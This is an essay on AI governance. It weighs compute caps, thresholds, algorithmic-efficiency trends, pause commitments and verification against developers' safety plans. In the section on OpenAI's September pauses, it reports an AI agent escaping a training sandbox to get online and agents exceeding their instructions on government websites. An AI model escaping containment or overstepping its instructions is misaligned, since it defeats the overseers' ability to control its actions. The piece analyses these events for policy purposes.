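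Methods have probably been improving faster since then because AI does a growing share of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that capability at Anthropic grew about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If better methods account for the whole acceleration, their efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast as before, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Efficiency had been tripling each year, so this speedup implies growth of 9-fold (3²) to 27-fold (3³) a year.

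The table shows what each rate would do to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's and New York's laws:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | FLOP needed after two years to match a 10^26 model | Months until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Lowest estimate | 3.9 × 10^25 | 59 |
| 3-fold | Average for 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |
| 9-fold | 2026, slower case | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 |
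| 27-fold | 2026, faster case | 1.4 × 10^23 | 8 |
| 60-fold | Highest estimate, 2023 to 2025 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 |

The earlier example cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would take about four months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, it could train an equally capable model in 13 days, and after two years of 27-fold annual gains, in about four hours. Anthropic's proposed federal law would have an agency review the threshold at least once a year. That schedule is adequate at the old threefold rate but much too slow at the new 27-fold rate. However, the 2026 rates are uncertain because they are extrapolated from one company's data over one year.

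Extra computation at run time makes training-compute thresholds even less reliable. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the threshold laws it surveys attaches any duty to running a model. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using more computation at run time "threatens to break this entire approach". Ord also sees a limit to the gains, since someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computing power might be unable to make good use of most of it.

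Falling prices soon make that kind of computation affordable for many more people. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Cheaper chips and competition are among the reasons prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to exclude both and attributes only about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms.

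Lawmakers can lower a compute threshold to keep up with efficiency gains, but each cut brings in more developers, and the threshold cannot be lowered forever. Anthropic accepted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and proposed 10^25 in 2026, a cut that roughly matches two years of threefold annual efficiency gains. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and wants governments to be able to halt AI development, concedes in *The Closing Window* that compute rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

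A better reply is that frontier training runs are still huge, since developers don't respond to better methods by buying fewer chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore still catches the most capable new models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, but misses the smaller models that reach the same abilities a year or two later. That gap is tolerable in a rule that only decides whom to test, a job *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes as an "initial filter". *Beyond Training* also keeps thresholds as a first screen. But the gap is a serious fault in a cap meant to keep a dangerous ability away from everyone.

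Algorithms also might not keep improving so fast under a cap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023, a period in which efficiency supposedly improved 22,000-fold. The innovations they tested explained less than a 10-fold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. Much of the rest appears only in large runs. They attribute most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind, the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and data. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical design that saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

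If that is right, growing compute produced part of what looks like algorithmic progress, and a cap on compute would slow that progress too. I would not rely on this too heavily, because researchers under a cap would look for methods that suit small runs, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP still allows runs far larger than those in the experiments.

### Would enforcement take global surveillance?

OpenAI's founders argued in 2023 that superintelligence would be hard to stop because its benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying to build it. Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. They concluded that "we have to get it right", which makes alignment the main protection.

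The argument is about stopping everyone, which is much harder than limiting the largest projects. The same post expressed hope that tracking compute and energy would make an international agency workable. The two claims are consistent only if monitoring large projects is far less intrusive than monitoring everyone.

Monitoring computing power is feasible for now because, as Barnett points out, chipmaking and AI computing power both remain highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, a sum that is hard to spend in secret. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of foreign sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Inspecting data centres is more like arms control than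 like spying on a population, and Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their mutual distrust.

However, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $23,500 per H100, the price implied by the Diffusion Rule's exemption, $3 billion would buy about 127,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks. Governments might also hide chips at military sites, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small clusters.

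The founders' argument is strongest when applied to restricting research. Barnett's regime would have to limit work on better algorithms, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. In a 2026 essay on such restraint, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says he thinks that becoming highly confident that no country was secretly improving its algorithms would take a surveillance apparatus "much scarier" than the one needed for chips. That is a good reason to doubt a ban lasting decades, but a weaker objection to a limit lasting a few years, because researchers with few chips can't run many experiments.

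Governments will also need more surveillance if they wait. A dangerous model that took 100,000 GPUs to train might run on a few, so inspectors would have to find small clusters as well. Barnett argues that deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines and nobody can yet prove to a rival that every copy is gone. People who fear global surveillance therefore have some reason to prefer early controls on training.

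### What would anyone do with the extra time?

Amodei says the question about a pause was always whether researchers could learn something useful in the extra time, since otherwise it would not reduce risk. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, so a pause "made little sense back then". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and so now favours slowing down. He adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how society should use AI.

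Amodei's account of 2023 is too narrow, because the time could also have been used for work other than experiments on models. Secure data centres, chip-tracking devices and methods of verifying a treaty all take years to develop, and none required a more capable model. He could fairly answer that an extra year is worth more when models can help with the research, as Greenblatt's estimates also imply.

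Carlsmith shows that the length of the delay a plan needs depends on how the extra time will be used. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so relying on them alone could take a very long time. AI systems could work faster, but a limit on computing power would then have to leave researchers enough chips to run them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would rather make people more intelligent first and have them solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods of raising intelligence to take more than a decade.

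Delay also does harm if safe superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, because many will die waiting for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate this harm, counting only the interests of people now alive. By Carlsmith's account, he finds that at most a few years of delay are worthwhile. In his model, how long to wait depends on how fast the risk falls, even if it starts at 99 percent.

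Carlsmith uses a background death rate of 0.75 percent a year and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence ended both, he estimates that another year of waiting would be justified if it reduced the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A year of research that cut the risk from 20 percent to 17 would easily justify the wait. A later year that cut it from 3 percent to 2.7 would do so only if the survival of civilisation counted, and not just the lives of present people.

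All of this concerns when to slow down and for how long. It gives no reason to prefer one kind of limit over another, because a month gained through a compute cap is as useful to an alignment researcher as one gained through a waiting period.

### Planning for what one can do

A company can immediately change how it trains its own models, but it can't limit anyone else's computing power. If authors should plan what they can carry out themselves, a company's plan will consist mainly of alignment, control and security, and governments will have to plan the rest. Google DeepMind's researchers defend the scope of their plan in roughly this way. Amodei's three steps towards pacing are also ordered by who can take them, from one company to the industry to several governments.

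Carlsmith similarly distinguishes individual from collective restraint. Without anyone else's agreement, a leading company can "burn" its lead by using the time for safety work, or drop out of the race and publish safety research for others. But a lead runs out, and a company that drops out does not remove the danger from its competitors.

The main problem with this defence is that developers don't consistently limit their plans to what they can do themselves. Anthropic can't enforce export controls or a federal testing law, yet it has written detailed proposals for both. A company that asks the US government to limit Chinese developers' chips could also ask it to limit everyone's. Some compute measures are also within a developer's own control. For example, a developer could promise to take smaller steps in scale between one tested model and the next.

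The defence works better for individual researchers. A researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks may have nothing to contribute to treaty verification, and making her try would be wasteful. If so, her silence about compute is not evidence that restricting it would fail.

### Is restriction politically out of reach?

In Carlsmith's experience, people worried about AI safety are sceptical of restraint mainly because they think "that will never work". A lasting limit needs both the United States and China to take part, willingly or under pressure. Their governments seem very unlikely to agree, and pursuing a hopeless treaty would take time away from alignment.

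Carlsmith shares some of this pessimism but thinks the reasoning is too quick. The value of extra effort depends on how much it changes the odds. Suppose a group could raise the chance of an effective agreement from 3 percent to 4, and the agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10. The group's work would reduce the overall risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Even though the agreement would probably still never happen, the work would be worth doing unless the same people could achieve more through alignment research.

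Political will can also change quickly once AI visibly transforms people's lives. Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation, which would help even without a treaty.

He also questions the assumption that each country does best by racing whatever its rival does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60 percent if the rival gets there first, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Suppose your government values a world it leads at 100, a shared one at 60, a rival-led one at 20 and extinction at zero. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 on average and holding back is worth 54. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 8, while joining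 in with an even chance of winning is worth 29, so each side does best by matching the other.

This is less discouraging than a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is always the better choice, but it is fragile. If your government valued the shared world at 55 instead of 60, rushing would be better in both cases. A government that doesn't believe in the 50 percent risk would also rush. Carlsmith argues that dismissing cooperation in advance can help make it impossible.

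Restraint seems feasible to Carlsmith only because frontier AI relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which he calls "a significant source of leverage". Algorithmic progress weakens that leverage. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the 27-fold yearly rate from the table, those times shrink to 8 and 17 months. However, a pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, and governments could tighten compute limits as methods improved. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

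Permission to resume AI development is harder to arrange than a halt. Before approving an American company's next model, an international body would have to examine the model's safety case, which might contain the company's most valuable secrets. If some of the inspectors worked for China, those secrets could end up in a hidden Chinese project. A national regulator would pose much less of this risk. This difficulty favours compute limits, since inspectors can count chips without learning how anyone's algorithms work.

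Carlsmith also worries that enforcing restraint could concentrate power dangerously or make democracies lose their lead. He still thinks restraint deserves serious effort, but he rejects the view that safety researchers should drop technical work to campaign for a ban. The political argument seems to justify at most this position, in which safety plans put more work into alignment than into compute limits but still include the limits.

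### Do developers believe what suits them?

Developers depend on buying more compute, which a cap would prevent. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Critics reason that people whose business depends on this growth will find arguments against limiting it, regardless of the truth.

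Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, and notes that the industry promotes leaders who already believe in building advanced AI. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that developers will support a proposal only if it protects their commercial position. But companies also have some incentive to accept a cap, because one that bound them all equally would spare each of them an expensive race and might protect the current leaders from newcomers.

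A developer's motive to hold a view is a reason to give less weight to its bare assurances, such as a claim that its safety research is going well, but it is not evidence that the view is false. The motive has little bearing on arguments that outsiders can check. Anyone can examine the estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, and the highest one cited here comes from MIRI, whose own proposals would be easier to defend if progress were slow.

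People without a stake in selling AI accept many of the developers' premises but don't generally accept that compute should come second. Ord thinks run-time computation undermines compute thresholds, and Barnett agrees that hidden research would be hard to detect. But Barnett still puts a compute limit at the centre of his plan, and Dean and Larsen want to cap the share of compute that companies spend on capability research. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". Hobbhahn and Greenblatt, who don't sell models either, left general compute limits out of their plans because they assumed nobody would impose them. MIRI has long argued that alignment is too hard to solve in time, so it isn't a neutral judge. Still, independent researchers seem to give compute a larger role whenever they assume a cooperative government, which developers rarely do.

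### Caps and other uses of compute

The arguments about surveillance and political feasibility count almost only against an international cap. California adopted its reporting threshold without China's consent or a global inspectorate, and a company can reserve chips for safety research without either. The argument about wasted time applied in 2023 to slowing AI by any method, and by Amodei's own account it no longer applies.

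Only the argument from algorithmic progress applies to most uses of compute. Triggers, caps and export controls all become less effective as dangerous abilities require fewer chips. Caps and export controls weaken most because they are meant to prevent someone from getting those abilities. The argument doesn't count against reserving compute for safety, because better methods let researchers do more with the same chips. The division of labour and commercial interest help explain why particular authors say little about compute, but neither is evidence about whether restricting it would work.

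## The objection that these plans lack an enforceable fallback

Some critics think that developers' plans are unsafe without a compute limit, whatever the reasons for leaving it out. They ask what a developer would do if its alignment methods failed. Their objection has six steps:

1. Alignment may fail.
2. If it does, developers will have to stop building more capable models.
3. When one developer stops, the others can carry on.
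4. Only a limit that the others can't evade would stop them too.
5. Compute is the most enforceable limit anyone has found.
6. A safety plan without a compute limit is therefore incomplete.

Most of this objection comes from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work. They argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, and that if only the cautious developers stop, the others will continue. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. They focus on compute because governments can find and count the chips. Barnett, one of Scher's co-authors, makes a similar case in his own work, and Aguirre's proposal for hard caps rests on much the same reasoning.

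Developers mostly accept the first three steps. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build powerful AI safely. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. The disagreement is about whether anything other than compute could stop the other developers.

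MIRI's draft agreement of 2025 is an example of a plan built around compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need official approval and monitoring. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Members would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and interview the people able to do it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its projects. The halt might last for decades.

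This proposal is not strictly a fallback, because the halt would come before alignment research. The difference matters when nobody notices that alignment has failed. Suppose the chance of failure is 20 percent, developers notice in time in half of those cases, and a fallback then works 60 percent of the time. The fallback would prevent 6 of the 20 percentage points of risk. A cap already in force could also prevent some of the failures that nobody noticed, but its drawbacks would affect everyone even if alignment was going well.

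### Four tests

A fallback needs four things:

- a trigger, meaning a condition stated in advance that tells people when to stop
- someone obliged to act on it, who can't simply waive the obligation
- a means of stopping developers who would rather continue
- a way for outsiders to verify that they have stopped

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic's in-house institute, sets similar requirements for a credible pause. The pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and developers must be able to verify that the others have stopped. The table applies the four tests to the main plans.

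| Plan | Trigger | Someone obliged to act | Means of stopping | Way to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes: Critical capability | Partly: OpenAI, under its own policy | Own models only | No: OpenAI judges its own models |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Partly: perplexity, but no number yet | No | No | No: nobody named to check |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Partly: AI that can automate AI research, if other conditions hold | Partly: Anthropic, under its own policy | Own models only | Partly: outside reviewers and evaluators |
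| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Yes: possible deaths or damage above a set amount | Partly: officials may act | Yes, in the United States | Partly: two outside assessments a year |
| Google DeepMind's technical plan | No: tests lead to safeguards, not a halt | No | Own models only | No |
| Hobbhahn's plan | Partly: leaders agree on the evidence beforehand | No | Own models only | Partly: audits, if governments require them |
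| Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap | Yes: models that could take over AI research and safety work | No: depends on a willing company | Own models only | No |
| Dean and Larsen's research cap | Yes: a fixed share of compute | Only if companies or governments adopt it | Slows research without stopping it | Largely: audited logs of chip use |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes: 10^24 FLOP | Yes: governments that sign | Yes: control of chips, then sanctions or more | Partly: inspectors on site, with better tools unfinished |

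Most plans written for a single company share two flaws: they depend on the company keeping its own promise, and they give it no way to stop anyone else. Anthropic's bill does better because it would let officials give orders to every American developer, but it would not require them to act.

MIRI's draft scores best, but no government has signed it. A company policy with a weak trigger can at least stop something tomorrow.

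### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's fallback used to be stronger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling got ahead of safety procedures.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which the company later widened. GovAI explains that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version of the policy onward, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to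 persuade the US government to regulate. It dropped the promise in February 2026.

According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't promise to stop, though it admitted that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, had not yet arisen. MIRI also thinks that a company can't prevent disaster by stopping alone, but it concluded that everyone has to stop together.

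Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two narrower commitments to delay. One applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research. The other applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and it commits Anthropic to wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither covers the case behind the objection, a close race against a careless competitor, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic has also revised the policy eight times since 2023, and its board could remove these commitments too.

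GovAI points out, however, that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. GovAI's reviewers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still saw a loss, because a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. They also worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

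A company that decides when to trigger its own fallback, pays for it and can rewrite it will usually find a reason not to use it. This supports the critics' demand for an outside authority, but it doesn't show that the authority has to control chips.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI, however, has paused training when no law required it to. On the weekend of 19 September, one of its agents got out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The following Friday, OpenAI also disclosed that it was reviewing several summer incidents in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. Hours later, it announced that it had paused training its latest models.

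OpenAI's pause in training was its second in three months. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the first followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and that the security upgrades OpenAI made afterwards proved insufficient. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI developed. The second pause also covered testing of OpenAI's most capable models, Constantin reports.

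These pauses suggest that a developer under commercial pressure will sometimes stop. But they were a response to visible accidents, and OpenAI alone decided when they began and what would end them. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is "confident". The pauses also placed no obligation on competitors, and the government did not want to impose one. President Trump had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reports.

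The two and a half hours also suggest that emergency stops that work through chips may be too slow. OpenAI was dealing with its own agent in its own training environment. A regulator who had to contact a cloud company, identify the right machines and order a shutdown would probably take longer, and a more capable agent could do much more in that time. A compute limit already in force avoids this problem because nobody has to react quickly.

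### The order of 12 June

In June the US government restricted access to a developer's models without restricting its chips. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. The restrictions lasted about three weeks.

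Officials feared that adversaries could jailbreak the models, based on a finding shared with the government by Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said that the finding was narrow, that other companies' models could do similar things, and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts called for an end to the restrictions, partly because the restrictions took good tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

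The order had mixed results on the four tests. It had no published trigger. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern, and CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the concerns "undefined". Nobody obliged the government to act, but once it did, Anthropic had to obey. The means of stopping worked fast, after about a day of tense calls. Verification was easy because any customer could see that the models were gone.

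The order didn't require Anthropic to stop training a successor, which would have been much harder to check. A government can withdraw a product by ordering the company to stop selling it. To halt development, it would need to know what the company's chips were doing or have someone inside the company. The order also worked because Anthropic is an American company that intended to comply. The Commerce Department couldn't have switched off a model that Moonshot was running in China.

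So the fourth step of the objection is too strong. A government with authority over a developer can use the law to stop that developer within days if it wants to.

### Law and evaluators in place of chips

The best reply to the objection is that evaluators can verify what developers do and law can make their commitments binding. Embedded evaluators can see a developer's training process and its models' behaviour, which a chip count doesn't reveal. Anthropic's draft bill would cover training as well as deployment, and would add the legal force that the company's own policy lacks. Together, the evaluators and the bill could provide all four parts of a fallback inside the United States, if Congress passed the bill and required action in some cases.

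Felstead (2026) warns on the legal site Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from coordinating a voluntary pause. A law would also help here, because a government-ordered halt would not depend on an agreement between the companies.

The reply is weak if no one can be compelled to slow down. *Scientific American* noted in June that no treaty obliges anyone to accept a slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that there was "zero chance" of one, and gave Elon Musk, not China, as his example (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for pacing in September, but that does not commit him to anything.

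In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the media, separately objects to AI companies setting their own pace at all. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose huge fines.

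Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for those employees' jobs. If the company's funders match the salaries, the evaluators will depend on those funders. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

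Karpf's argument is about who decides, so it would apply equally to a compute cap that the companies designed and policed themselves. It is convincing on voluntary evaluators, and the history of Anthropic's promise to pause supports his prediction that companies revise commitments that become inconvenient. It is less convincing when it accuses Anthropic more generally of wanting the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic had already asked in June for a law that could block its own models, and in November, two months after Karpf wrote, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory. The June order shows that government control has problems too if officials can act without giving reasons.

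Even a good American law would not answer the international part of the objection. Governments have many ways to control their own companies, and China's could presumably order its developers to stop, just as Washington can. But each government would want proof that the other had done so, and it has few ways to check on a rival it doesn't trust. Each would sooner admit inspectors who count chips than evaluators who work inside its leading laboratories.

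### Overhang and unfinished tools

Two further replies concern whether a compute limit would work. One is that a limit leaves an overhang, since the chips remain and a country could quickly put them to use. Scher and colleagues concede this. A country that expelled its inspectors and had 100,000 H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just over three weeks. Other governments would have to notice, agree on a response and carry it out in that time. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would extend the warning time to a decade or more, but the world could no longer use existing AI models, which the draft agreement is meant to allow. The MIRI researchers rely instead on strong verification and governments willing to enforce the agreement.

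The overhang is a good reason to doubt that a limit on chips alone would hold for long. But a pause with no control over chips would leave the same hardware available and unmonitored, so the overhang does little to support choosing such a pause instead.

The other reply is that the tools for verifying chip use aren't ready, which is largely true. Scher and colleagues write that remote attestation, in which a chip reports what software it is running, is at an early stage, and that owners could evade it by never updating their chips. For now, inspectors would first have to find the chips and then need ongoing physical access to them. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms later. Anthropic is also pessimistic, since training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

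On-site inspection is an old method, though, and governments could use it before the better tools exist. It would be intrusive and expensive, and it would miss chips that a state hid well. Whether it is good enough depends on how much hidden compute a dangerous project needs. A frontier run today takes tens of thousands of chips, so inspectors could miss quite a few small sites without missing a frontier run. In any case, the difficulty Anthropic describes would affect any international pause, including the one Anthropic says it would probably join.

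### Can governments add a compute limit later?

If alignment is going well, capping compute now would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. A developer can therefore reply that governments should wait for clear evidence of failure before limiting it. Waiting would preserve the benefits of AI in the meantime, and a visible failure might create the political will that is missing today.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons against waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so governments might act too late. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. A model that can automate AI research might also find more efficient methods that would offset restrictions on hardware. During the wait, chips spread to more places, and states may begin to build secret facilities.

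The time needed to build the machinery therefore matters a great deal. The table assumes that governments want to keep everyone below the capability that a 10^24 FLOP training run produces today, and that algorithms keep improving while governments prepare. Threefold a year is the old average rate of improvement, and ninefold is the slower of the two estimates for 2026.

| Years of preparation | Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap needed by then (FLOP) | Time for a single H100 to reach it |
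|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 21 years |
| 3 | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.4 years |
| 5 | 3-fold | 4.1 × 10^21 | 96 days |
| 1 | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 years |
| 3 | 9-fold | 1.4 × 10^21 | 32 days |
| 5 | 9-fold | 1.7 × 10^19 | 10 hours |

No method that a free country would accept can enforce a cap that a single chip can exceed overnight. Efficiency may not keep growing ninefold a year for five years, and a government that cared only about much stronger models could set a higher cap. Even so, the preparation is worth little if it takes more than a few years.

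Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of missiles and inspected each other's bases, as proof that verification is possible. But it adds that such regimes took decades to build, and that "We don't have that long." Negotiating that treaty took only about six years, from 1981 to 1987, but the negotiators drew on earlier arms control talks and on satellites that both countries already had, and nothing comparable exists for chips.

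The reply is therefore reasonable about the cap itself, since governments can quickly prohibit large training runs. But it is mistaken about the preparation needed to enforce one, because governments can't quickly locate millions of chips, train inspectors, design tamper-resistant hardware or persuade a rival to admit inspectors. Most of this work could begin without limiting anyone's training. Scher and colleagues propose starting this way, with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions as political will grows. The tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act is a small step in the same direction, although its purpose is to prevent smuggling.

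Among the developers, Anthropic comes closest to accepting this. Its institute has promised to research and help build systems that would let developers confirm that others had stopped. Anthropic hasn't committed to including chip tracking in those systems, and its export control proposals would track chips only to keep them from China. A chip register that also covered American data centres would serve both verification and export control, and it would give the United States something to offer in return if it asked to inspect China's data centres.
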